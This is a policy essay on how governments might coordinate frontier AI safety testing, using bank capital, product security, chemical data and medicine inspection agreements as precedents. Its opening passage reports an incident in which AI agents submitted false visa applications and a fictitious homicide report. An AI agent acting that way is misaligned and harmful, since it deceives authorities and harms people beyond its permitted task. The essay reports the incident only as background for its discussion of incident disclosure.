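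A government can be cautious about one kind of information and open about another. In October 2026, the US administration that wanted to see new models first also demanded openness about incidents, after Anthropic reported that its agents had submitted false visa applications and a fictitious homicide report. The president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that notifying the authorities was "not optional". Its head, Jay Clayton, demanded full transparency with those affected and the public, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The statement did not specify penalties.

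MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was still designing its reporting process in mid-October and considering whether to make reports mandatory. Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, which could help the government connect incidents with secret knowledge of attackers but could also make reports harder to share abroad if officials classify them.

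### When one government makes a company publish

Once a document is public, every regulator can read it. If California makes a developer publish its safety framework and the EU makes it publish a summary of its training data, Kenyan officials can use both without passing a law or negotiating with anyone. For each kind of information, the public record therefore contains at least what the strictest government requires developers to publish. Free-riding does no damage because an additional reader places almost no burden on the developer or the government that required publication.

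Developers' public disclosures weaken the limit that the most cautious member sets, because a government can refuse to share its own files but cannot easily stop others from using what a developer has published elsewhere. Signatories to the Paris Call, a declaration from the November 2026 meeting in France, also plan to put non-sensitive test results in a common public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The repository's value will depend heavily on who decides which results are sensitive.

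Compulsory publication also has drawbacks. A developer may leave doubts out of a report that competitors and critics will read, even if it would have disclosed them to a regulator in confidence. A published summary can satisfy the law but omit the settings and logs that another institute needs to repeat a test. And if one government made evaluators publish their full question sets, developers everywhere could train on them, so even governments that had kept the questions secret could no longer rely on the test.

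## What happened when regulators in other fields joined up?

The Network's joint tests have never kept a model off the market. Regulators of banks, computer security products, chemicals and medicines have made agreements with much more at stake. The common standard clearly fell only for computer security products, and the governments that objected were probably the more demanding ones.

### Bank capital: a minimum backed by market power

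Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. In the mid-1980s, governments disagreed about how much capital banks needed and what counted as capital. According to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, Japanese banks traditionally had much lower capital ratios than American and most European banks. Swiss banks had been able to count hidden reserves as capital since 1961. British supervisors considered subordinated debt, which a failing bank repays only after paying its other creditors, comparable to shareholders' money, while American agencies disagreed among themselves.

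Supervisors from the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich countries, could already discuss this in the Basel Committee, which their central bank governors had set up at the end of 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed. But bank capital became an urgent issue only under pressure from the US Congress. In 1983, after the Latin American debt crisis, Congress demanded a review of the capital rules for large American banks. It also wanted other countries to adopt similar rules so that American banks would not be at a disadvantage. In 1984 Paul Volcker, chairman of the US central bank, suggested to his fellow governors that banks hold capital worth 5% of their assets, but they rejected the idea.

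The United States and the United Kingdom then bypassed the committee. In January 1987 they announced a bilateral agreement with a common definition of capital and a common way of weighting assets by risk. The implied threat was that foreign banks would have to meet the new standard to do business in New York and London. Japan joined the agreement later that year, and in December the whole committee agreed on a common framework. The G10 governors approved the Basel Accord in July 1988.

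The threat worked by making refusal expensive. Suppose the stricter rule would cost a country's banks 4 units. The country refuses if refusing costs nothing, but accepts if refusing would cost its banks 6 units of business in New York and London, although it would still rather nobody had proposed the rule. The most reluctant party has so much influence under Underdal's law because refusing normally leaves it no worse off, but the threat changed that.

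The Accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan at full weight, and $1.6 million for the same loan at a weight of 20%. At least half of the capital had to be core capital, mainly shareholders' money and disclosed reserves. The rest could include hidden reserves and subordinated debt, so governments that had long accepted these could continue to.

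The 8% ratio was lower than the 10% the committee had considered in 1985 and the 9% it had considered in 1987, but higher than what banks in the least demanding member countries had. The committee's calculations showed that French and Japanese banks had too little capital for the ratios under discussion, while Swiss banks would have no difficulty. American and British banks could comply only if subordinated debt counted as capital. The economist Charles Goodhart thinks 8% emerged naturally because most banks were already between 7% and 10%. If he is right, the Accord mostly formalized existing practice and brought banks with less capital up to that level.

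Scholars disagree about what the Accord was for. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein emphasised American and British leadership and a growing awareness of the risks in banking. In his account, the two leading financial powers helped the others reach a safer banking system, which benefits everyone. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue instead that countries agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to remove the option of keeping the existing rules. They present the Accord as a deliberate transfer, in which American politicians solved a problem at home partly at foreign banks' expense.

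The sequence of events supports Oatley and Nabors's account of how the deal was made. Volcker's proposal failed when the other governors could refuse it without consequence, whereas the committee reached agreement within a year of the bilateral deal. The sequence is weaker evidence about motives, because a government can use pressure to get a rule that makes everyone safer. In a third account, the historian Alexis Drach attributes the Accord partly to European governments that wanted common rules and better-capitalised banks anyway. Pressure probably explains the speed of the agreement and Japan's acceptance better than it explains Europe's acceptance.

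The standard eventually spread beyond the governments that had negotiated it to virtually every country with internationally active banks, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. In September 1993, the committee confirmed that the G10's international banks met the minimum. The committee has since grown to include 45 institutions across 28 jurisdictions. Members may set stricter rules than the standard requires.

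Meeting the ratio did not guarantee that banks were safe. The Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, doubted that the Accord had strengthened the banking system or made competition fairer. The ratio also let banks hold little capital against assets with low weights. With $8 million of capital, a bank could make $100 million of loans at full weight or $500 million at a weight of 20%. In the second case, its capital would be only 1.6% of its assets. BIS acknowledges that banks entered the 2007–09 financial crisis with too much leverage, meaning too many assets for their capital. The committee added a limit on total leverage only after that crisis, though the governors had turned down that kind of rule in 1984.

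Measurement also became less uniform. From the end of 1997, banks could use their own models to calculate their capital requirements for market risks, subject to strict conditions, and the next version of the standard allowed wider use of banks' own models. The committee later found a worrying degree of variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. Two banks could both report 8% and have quite different protection against losses. This problem was not visible in the text of the standard, where the minimum had not changed. Since 2012, committee members have reviewed each other's rules, and many governments corrected theirs during the reviews.

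### Product security: the worldwide level fell

Governments that buy firewalls or smart cards want an independent check that the products are secure. In the 1990s, North American and European governments used different criteria for these checks, so a manufacturer might have to pay for several evaluations of the same product. In October 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed an agreement to recognise one another's certificates, as Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998) reported. The agreement was based on a shared standard, the Common Criteria, which was to replace the US National Security Agency's "Orange Book".

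The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level shows how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, so a product at EAL4 is not necessarily more secure than one at EAL2. At the lowest level, evaluators mainly test whether the product works as described, while at the highest they also require a mathematical analysis of its design.

Six more countries joined on 23 May 2000, for a total of thirteen, according to NSA's *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000). The text that took effect that day, CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), covered levels 1 to 4. (CCRA stands for Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement.) Its members built trust in one another's work in several ways:

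- Each national certification body needed the unanimous consent of the existing members, after a trial in which they observed it at work.
- Members were to reassess each body at least every five years, although these assessments were voluntary.
- Laboratories needed accreditation or an equivalent legal basis, and the certification body had to monitor their evaluations.
- A country without any laboratories could join as a "consumer", which accepts certificates but issues none.

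The members also kept several ways out. A member could refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national law, or if the product would be used to protect classified information. It could leave by giving written notice, and no member could enforce the arrangement in court.

In September 2012, the management committee met in Paris and agreed that groups of agencies, manufacturers and laboratories would write detailed requirements for each type of product, known as a collaborative protection profile. Under the plan, if a certificate did not follow such a profile, nations would recognize it only up to EAL2. According to CCRA (2012), every nation accepted the idea of the profiles, but two objected to the limit, and the committee planned workshops to win them over.

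The revised arrangement replaced the old one on 8 September 2014, with a transition until September 2017 for certificates already in progress. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from BSI, Germany's information security agency, lists 25 nations that had signed by then. A German EAL5 certificate that did not follow a profile had counted as EAL4 in other member countries, but now counted as EAL2. The German evaluation was as thorough as before, but a foreign buyer who wanted more assurance than EAL2 could no longer rely on the arrangement for it.

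European countries had a separate agreement, known as SOG-IS after the group of senior officials that drew it up. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* shows that it was always more ambitious than the worldwide arrangement, though its general level of recognition also fell.

| From | Worldwide arrangement | European agreement |
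|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Not yet in its 2000 form | Up to EAL7 |
| 2000 | Up to EAL4 | Up to EAL7 |
| 2010 | Up to EAL4 | Up to EAL4; up to EAL7 for smart cards and similar devices |
| 2014 | Up to EAL2, or a collaborative protection profile | As in 2010, with a second specialist field in preparation |

The smaller group, SOG-IS, recognised certificates at the highest levels only in specialist fields. Its *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) required a certification body to give additional proof of competence before other members would accept its high-level certificates in such a field. When the agreement took effect, only the French, German, British and Dutch bodies had qualified for smart cards, and Spain's qualified in 2013. Members also planned to work together on attackers' methods. They excluded purely commercial certification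 bodies, which the worldwide arrangement allowed. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, later listed hardware with security boxes as a second field in which members recognised its certificates up to EAL7.

The 2014 revision lowered the common limit from EAL4 to EAL2 as membership grew, but the least demanding members probably didn't force the change with a veto. If they had, most governments would be expected to have wanted a higher limit while a few held out for a lower one. The two recorded objections were to the lower limit, so they probably came from more demanding members. The 2000 text required unanimity for any change, so either objector should have been able to keep EAL4. European countries could accept EAL2 more easily if they still had SOG-IS, but the published record does not name the objectors or explain why they gave way.

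The members gave comparability as their reason for lowering the limit. CCRA's *Vision Statement* called for results that different laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable cost, and for recognition based on the common level that the new profiles could achieve. It also called for better general security in ordinary certified products. Both aims are compatible with a lower assurance level, because a thorough examination against requirements the manufacturer chose may be less useful than a simpler test of the features that matter. But the lower limit alone does not show that security rose, and producing better profiles for every type of product was harder than promising them.

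A shortage of trusted evaluators may explain part of the decline in Europe. Until 2010, members accepted high-level certificates from only a few certification bodies. The new agreement let more countries issue certificates at EAL4, but reserved higher recognition for those that had proved their skills. Italy joined the countries issuing at EAL4 in 2010, and Norway and Sweden followed in 2013. On this explanation, the least capable members affected the level recognized across the whole group, while the most capable could still accept each other's higher-level certificates.

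Both arrangements are still changing. Cyprus joined the worldwide one as a consumer in August 2025 (Common Criteria Portal, *News and Events*, 2025). The EU has built on SOG-IS to create a certification scheme under EU law, according to the European Commission's regulation for the scheme. This gave the smaller group a stronger legal basis but may have reduced wider recognition. Eurosmart (2024), which represents the digital security industry, called international recognition a significant uncertainty and asked governments to uphold the worldwide arrangement until the EU scheme had an equivalent agreement.

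### Chemical safety data: common methods, separate decisions

New chemical laws in the 1970s could have forced companies to repeat the same toxicity tests for each market. Governments required different tests and had different rules for performing them. They also had reason to distrust foreign data, and sometimes domestic data. In the United States, investigators had found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing firms, had fabricated results, and regulators responded with rules on how laboratories must work.

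In May 1981 the members of the OECD, 24 at the time, adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by an OECD test guideline and follows the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, regulators in the other member countries must accept the data for their own assessments. The guideline describes how to run the test, such as how many animals or doses to use. Good laboratory practice requires the laboratory to write a study plan in advance, keep the raw data and have staff who aren't working on the study check it.

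A second decision, in 1989, required governments to inspect the laboratories and audit their studies. Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join. A newcomer first accepts the members' data while it sets up its own inspections. The members accept its data only after they have evaluated those inspections. India, Brazil and South Africa have joined this way.

The agreement left each government to set its own level of safety, so there was no common level for the least demanding member to lower. A strict government can require more tests than its neighbours, and two governments can read the same study and reach opposite decisions on whether to allow the chemical. They have given up only the right to demand that a valid study be repeated because it was done abroad. Governments with different policies can accept this much more easily than a common rule on which chemicals to ban.

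In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemicals programme, which has Mutual Acceptance of Data at its centre, saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year after costs. Most of the savings come from companies not having to repeat tests. The OECD runs the programme, so it has an interest in a high figure, and any such estimate depends on guessing how many duplicate tests governments would otherwise have required. It is still hard to doubt that the programme saves money, because a single long-term animal study can be very expensive. Avoiding duplicate studies also reduces the number of laboratory animals used.

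The common methods can stay in use after they should have been replaced. The OECD's guideline for the classic test of what dose of a substance kills half the animals dates from 1981, and members deleted it only in 2002, after developing alternatives that used fewer animals. Two decades is slow, but the data did not become worthless while governments argued about replacing the test, because a poison's effect on rats did not change in that time.

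### Medicine factories: one inspectorate at a time

The United States and the EU both inspect the factories that make medicines for their markets, and for years they often inspected the same ones. Their aims were similar, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a single federal agency, while each EU country has its own inspectorate and accepts the others' work. To accept European inspections, the FDA had to trust every one of those inspectorates, however much they varied.

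The United States and Europe first tried to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories through an annex to a trade agreement they signed in 1998. It set a three-year transition in which each side would decide whether the other's inspectorates were equivalent to its own, but they never completed it. A 2012 US law gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectorates, and from 2014 FDA staff observed European inspectorates as they audited one another.

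The two sides signed a new version of the annex in 2017. The EU accepted the FDA's capability that summer, and on 1 November the FDA recognised the inspectorates of eight EU countries: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It added the rest of the EU's 28 members at the time as it finished assessing them, ending with Slovakia on 11 July 2019.

The FDA could rely on the inspectorates it had approved while it assessed the others, so the slowest did not hold up the rest. If it had needed to approve all 28 first, it could not have used a French report until it had assessed Slovakia's inspectors. It also did not have to lower its requirements to let everyone in at once. The EU wanted recognition for all its members, so the two sides set a target of July 2019 for completing the assessments, which gave the remaining inspectorates a reason to prepare.

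Neither side had to weaken its manufacturing rules. Each usually relies on the other's inspection reports but can still inspect a factory itself if it has a reason to. The first stage left out some products, including vaccines. In 2023 the two sides extended the arrangement to veterinary medicines, again beginning with only some of the EU's inspectorates. The main benefit is that inspectors can spend more time on factories elsewhere, which should improve safety if those factories are riskier. However, fewer duplicate inspections do not prove that medicines have become safer.

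### Why the standards landed where they did

| | Bank capital | Product security | Chemical data | Medicine factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What members share** | A minimum ratio | Recognition of certificates | Acceptance of test data | Reliance on inspection reports |
| **Market power** | Decisive: access to New York and London | Moderate: sales to governments | Widely spread among large markets | Two large markets of similar weight |
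| **Can others see whether members comply?** | Partly: banks report ratios, but calculate risk differently | Partly: public certificates and voluntary assessments | Mostly: inspections and stored raw data | Mostly: observed audits and inspection reports |
| **Members at the start** | The G10 countries | 5 in 1998, 13 by 2000 | 24 | The US and the EU, with 28 inspectorates |
| **Ways out** | Not legally binding, but staying out could cost banks business | Refuse a certificate or leave by notice | Few for members, though each sets its own safety rules | Inspect again, stop relying on an inspectorate, or end the agreement |
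| **Where the standard landed** | Above the weakest banks' position, below the most ambitious proposals | General level fell from EAL4 to EAL2 | No common safety level | Each side kept its own rules |

Market power mattered most where the agreement required some members to change their conduct. Japanese and French banks had to find more capital, so their governments had good reason to delay unless they were pressured or got something in return. Mutual Acceptance of Data, by contrast, was reciprocal, and a company in any member country could use its studies in all of them. Governments could therefore see the advantage without being threatened.

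The number of members seems to matter more when they must trust one another's expert judgement than when they only need to follow the same written procedure. In product security, the smaller European group recognised deeper evaluations than the worldwide arrangement did. The OECD's agreement began with more members than the worldwide arrangement, but it never had to lower a common level because it never set one.

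Being able to opt out easily did not have a consistent effect either. Security agencies might never have joined an arrangement that forced them to trust a foreign certificate for classified systems. The exception that let them refuse one did little harm to the other members, because it applied only to the use of a particular product. The FDA's right to repeat an inspection served a similar purpose. But Basel had more influence over national rules because a bank could not easily avoid the main financial centres.

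In chemicals and medicines, governments could rely on each other's laboratories and inspectors because they had first examined how they worked. In banking, the Basel Committee set a minimum capital ratio in 1988 but didn't begin systematic reviews of its members' rules until 2012. During that time, banks gained more freedom to calculate their own risks. The Basel case is closer to a minimum standard weakening in practice than to the least demanding government openly bargaining for a lower one.

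All four agreements lasted long enough to have a history, so they are better evidence of how a standard can survive than of how often one does. Other regulators must have given up without leaving much of a record. Even the failed transatlantic annex of 1998 would be easy to overlook if the same two parties had not returned to it.

### What AI testing shares, and what it lacks

The AI institutes face the same duplication of work that brought these regulators together, since several governments may ask a developer for similar tests. The institutes also vary greatly in capacity. The Common Criteria admit countries that use certificates without issuing any, and a Network member that relies on the results of better-equipped institutes is in roughly the same position. Like security evaluators, the institutes need expert judgement, handle trade secrets and serve governments that keep some systems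 classified.

The United States is in a different position on AI than it was on banking in 1987. It hosted powerful banks then and wanted stricter rules for everyone, because Congress had demanded tighter supervision at home. It now hosts most of the leading AI developers, but no federal law requires them to submit to tests. A government that holds its own companies to a strict duty has a reason to press for the same duty on their foreign competitors. Without that duty at home, the same commercial interest can lead it to oppose foreign rules.

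Checking compliance is also harder for AI. A chemical company can send the same substance to a laboratory in Japan or Germany, and an inspector can walk through a factory. An institute may get access to a model for only a few days, through a connection that the developer controls, and the developer may change the model afterwards. AI evaluators lack a widely accepted accreditation system like the one for Common Criteria laboratories. In the Network's first joint test, even capable teams found errors only after comparing code and transcripts.

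AI differs from these fields most in having no stable test methods. Bank regulators took four years to get from Volcker's proposal to the Accord, and banks had until 1992 to comply. The security arrangement took five years to get from its Paris decision to the end of the transition. Recognition of the last EU inspectorate came 21 years after the first transatlantic agreement on medicine factories. These delays were tolerable because the capital ratio, the assurance levels and the manufacturing rules still meant much the same at the end.

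An AI benchmark may stop being useful before one such negotiation ends. At least two of the three benchmarks in the Network's 2024 pilot were probably too easy from the start. Developers can also train a model on a test's questions, a problem that chemical testing doesn't have. If governments spent five years agreeing to accept one another's scores on a particular benchmark, those scores might no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones by the time they agreed.

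Good laboratory practice has stayed useful longer than individual toxicity tests because it covers how a laboratory plans a study, records its data and checks for errors. The Network's 2026 guide includes some similar advice, such as keeping full logs and recording the model version. Regulators could assess whether an institute follows such practices without first agreeing on a permanent benchmark. They would then know that a score was honestly obtained, but they would still have to decide whether the test remained a good measure of the danger.

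## Can a coalition without the United States and China set the standard?

A coalition without the two leading AI powers can probably set rules for the models that developers want to sell in its market. It has much less influence over models companies use only internally. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of governments tried to agree on frontier AI safety without the United States and China. Most of their power over developers comes from the European Union, the only large market in either group with binding rules for frontier models.

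### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement with other leaders during the UN General Assembly. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders asked three groups to act:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
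- **Governments** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should explore creating an international institution for AI.

The wording on testing is stronger than anything the Network has agreed on, but the leaders addressed it to companies, and no leader promised to pass a law making the tests compulsory. Four of the signatories, Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, still relied on voluntary testing at the start of the year. The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds at which governments would intervene (Hindustan Times, 2026). Leaving out the most reluctant governments may have produced more ambitious wording, as Underdal's law would predict, but it did not make any signatory's own tests stricter.

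Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because it includes both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. That total matches the list in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries plus the Commission, probably because she counted Finland twice, although another country could have joined overnight, since the statement remained open.

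### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants on 9 November, some of them by video. They included the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan, the US Treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting ended with a declaration, published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to ABC Color, the signatories made these commitments:

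- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, using the Network's work. It will concentrate on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers.
- They will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.
- They will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and consider a dedicated arrangement for cooperation.
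- Developers will publish their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down.
- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The Network has done only part of the work this framework needs, because its July guide leaves out tests of agents and of a model's safeguards. The Network also has not agreed on a report template, so the Paris signatories will have to agree on one before they can publish results in a standard format. If they rely on the Network, the United States will still have some influence over their methods, because it helps write the Network's guides.

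Six countries and ten companies signed, according to the Canadian outlet BetaKit. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, but not Google or Meta. Some reports mention seven companies, but that is the number that took part in the meeting.

The next table shows which Network members signed each text. The last column covers the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led agreement on the security of AI supply chains.

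| Network member | Call for Control (September) | Paris Call (November) | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | – | Signed |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | – |
| European Union | Signed by the Commission's president | – | Expected to sign |
| France | – | Signed | – |
| Japan | – | Attended the meeting | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | – | – |
| Singapore | Signed | – | Signed |
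| South Korea | – | – | Signed |
| United Kingdom | – | Attended the meeting | Signed |
| United States | – | Attended the meeting | Signed |

Canada was the only Network member to sign both calls. Finland and the Netherlands, which the EU represents in the Network, also signed both, as did Norway and Bahrain. The table shows only the first signatories, and both calls remained open to others.

Signatures are a poor guide to how strict a government is. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France had not signed the September text, and the Commission did not sign the November one. Neither absence is likely to mean opposition to mandatory tests, because the AI Act applies in France and the Commission enforces it. A country with no testing law could sign either text without changing anything at home.

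### How a strict market can raise standards elsewhere

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described one way this can happen, which he called the California effect. In 1970, the US Congress let California set stricter car emission standards than the rest of the country. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met California's standards. In 1990, Congress raised the national standards to California's level.

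Vogel's explanation depends on companies' political interests as well as their sales. A company that has already paid to meet a strict foreign rule has less reason to oppose the same rule at home. It may even support the rule, because competitors that sell only in the home market would face new costs. German carmakers had already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, which made it easier for Germany to support strict European rules. The effect requires a rich market with strict rules, and exporters with enough influence at home to change the law.

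Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described a related process in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies sometimes follow an EU rule everywhere because one product or procedure costs less than several. This can spread the rule even if no other government adopts it. Foreign governments may later copy the rule into their own laws, partly because their exporters already comply. Bradford sets five conditions for the effect:

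| Bradford's condition | Does it hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|
| The market is large | Yes for general products, since the EU has about 450 million people |
| The regulator has the capacity to enforce its rules | Partly: the AI Office has strong powers but few staff |
| The government is willing to set strict rules | Yes in law, although enforcement began only in August 2026 |
| Companies cannot avoid the rule by moving | Yes for sales to Europeans, but not for research or internal use elsewhere |
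| One version for the whole world is cheaper or easier | Yes for training a model, but much less for its safeguards and release date |

The California effect is harder to apply to AI. Nearly all the large American developers want European customers, so a US law modelled on Europe's would give exporters little advantage over competitors that sell only at home. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed new legislation, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, but the year's incidents explain the proposal at least as well as compliance with EU rules does. New York based much of its law on California's, so US states may be more likely than Congress to copy a strict rule.

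### A different version, a delay or a withdrawal

A developer that dislikes the coalition's rules has three main alternatives to following them worldwide. It can offer a different version there, release the model later, or stay out. Companies have tried all three in Europe:

- **A different version.** In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models kept the versions that process images from users in the EU, but allowed those users to have the text-only versions.
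- **A delay.** Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 and to EU users in July.
- **A withdrawal.** OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data-protection authority. It returned about four weeks later with more privacy information and an age check.

These disputes were mainly about data protection and regulatory uncertainty, so they are better evidence of what companies can do than of how companies would respond to a safety test. They also show that a withdrawal can be brief when the regulator's demands are specific and easy to meet.

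Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive. If a developer removes a dangerous ability during training, or protects the model's weights better, people everywhere benefit. But safeguards are often separate from the model, such as software that checks users' requests. A developer can vary that software by location, so a rule about safeguards could affect only the region that adopts it.

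Release dates are even easier to vary. Suppose a model will earn 10 units a month, 2 of them from the coalition's market, for ten months until a better one replaces it. The coalition requires tests that cost 3 units, and the developer cannot sell the model there until they are finished.

| Developer's choice | Earnings if tests take one month | Earnings if tests take three months |
|---|---|---|
| Test first, then release everywhere | 87 | 67 |
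| Release elsewhere at once, and in the coalition after the tests | 95 | 91 |
| Never release in the coalition | 80 | 80 |

The developer earns the most by delaying the release only in the coalition. Staying out of the coalition's market would earn more only if the tests took more than eight and a half months. Doubling the coalition's share of the market to 4 units a month would cut the earnings from staying out to 60. A regional delay would still earn more than a worldwide one. If the tests take a month, the regional delay would earn 93 and the worldwide delay 87.

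A coalition can therefore make a developer test a model, but the developer may release it elsewhere before the results are in. The tests may still benefit outsiders, because the developer will probably fix a serious fault everywhere once it knows about it. But during the month of testing, someone outside the coalition could use the model to attack computers inside it.

Short tests reduce this problem. If launching twice is expensive, a developer also has a reason to delay its release everywhere until the tests are done. In the example, with an extra cost of 10 units, a one-month regional delay would earn the developer 85, less than the 87 it would earn by releasing everywhere after the tests. The AI Act keeps the delay fairly short because it does not normally require approval before release.

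### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The best current test of Europe's market power is whether the Commission can obtain information from American developers. Following its first formal requests in August, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. Uuk cites a report by Rapporteur that the questions covered:

- how many incidents had happened, and where they had affected the EU;
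- how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices;
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

A company cannot avoid these questions by giving Europeans a different version of its product. Its answers could also help regulators understand how it works outside Europe, because it is likely to have one security team and one procedure for assessing risk. Regulators may therefore find it easier to use market access to obtain information than to change the company's worldwide release schedule.

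A company that doesn't answer risks losing access to the EU market as well as being fined. If it makes 20% of its turnover in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it nearly seven times the maximum fine, which is 3% of turnover. But the Commission would have to be willing to remove a product that European businesses depend on. A threat to restrict one new model might be easier to believe than a threat to remove them all.

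The requests do not yet show that the Commission can make these companies change their conduct. In November it was still gathering information, and it was still unsettled how far the AI Act applied to unreleased models. In their open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

The wider coalition would not automatically benefit from Europe's power to get answers from companies. Canada and Kenya signed a call for governments to share reports of serious incidents, but neither has a right to see the answers a company gives the Commission under EU law. For countries outside Europe to benefit much, the Commission would have to publish some of its findings or negotiate a way to share them in confidence.

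### What the United States can withhold

The US government has objected to foreign AI rules for some time. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry and criticised foreign governments for tightening their rules on American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. More recently, his administration urged G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

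The objection has a reasonable economic basis. A foreign regulator gets much of the safety from strict tests, while American companies and workers bear much of the cost of slower development. The regulator may therefore demand more testing than it would if it had to pay the full cost, which is the reverse of free-riding. The argument is weaker when a model could harm people in the regulator's own country, since that government has a clear responsibility to protect them.

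Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports a more practical doubt among sceptics in Brussels, who note that most leading developers are outside Europe. The Commission has the legal power to demand access to a model's weights, but the weights and the people who understand them are usually in the United States. The US government has already shown that it can bar foreigners from a model. If it forbade a developer to give the Commission access, the developer would have to break either American or European law. It would probably obey its home government and take the model off the European market. That would reduce the risk to Europeans of misuse by their own residents, but their regulators would know no more about a model that people elsewhere could still use.

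The coalition's members also depend on the United States for advanced chips, and on one another for the materials and equipment used to make them. Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure these supply chains. The United States and nine partners signed its San Francisco Declaration shortly before an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to A News, the signatories want to protect sensitive technologies and AI infrastructure, and to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. Working groups will deal with innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security.

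Governments evidently do not have to choose between the San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both. The Commission, Germany and the Netherlands had also signed the Call for Control, and a US official expected them to join the supply-chain agreement the following week. Six of the ten Network members signed the declaration, including all four that had stayed out of both calls. This could mean that governments with close technological ties to Washington avoid texts it dislikes, but the overlap in signatories is evidence against that explanation.

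Pax Silica does not deal with testing, so joining it does not commit a government to light rules. It could still make strict rules riskier, because a government that depends on the group for chips has more to lose from a dispute with Washington, even if nobody openly links chips to AI rules. The group could also help the coalition if its members later made good testing a condition of access to chips, but the United States would have to support the tests.

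The United States and China could also settle some questions between themselves. On 20 September, the day before the Call for Control appeared, their senior officials promised further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. After Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

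An agreement between the United States and China on what counts as a serious incident could become the default elsewhere, much as the Anglo-American agreement on bank capital shaped the Basel Accord. Other governments would want their warnings to fit the categories used by the countries with the most advanced models. But Britain and the United States were allies with similar aims for their banks, while the United States and China are rivals with very different testing rules. They may find it easier to warn each other of an emergency than to agree on how to test a model, which would leave room for other countries to develop the tests.

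### Europe tries again after the midterms

The EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the US midterm elections in November. The Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that European officials hoped a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would make a deal more likely. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

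A friendlier Congress could hold hearings, fund more government testing or pass a law on frontier models. The president could veto such a law, and an override would need two-thirds of each chamber. A treaty needs both the president's cooperation and two-thirds of the Senate. The midterms therefore probably improved the chances of a domestic law more than the chances that the United States will join a global pact. The administration could still block a text in the G7 and the G20, where governments normally decide by consensus.

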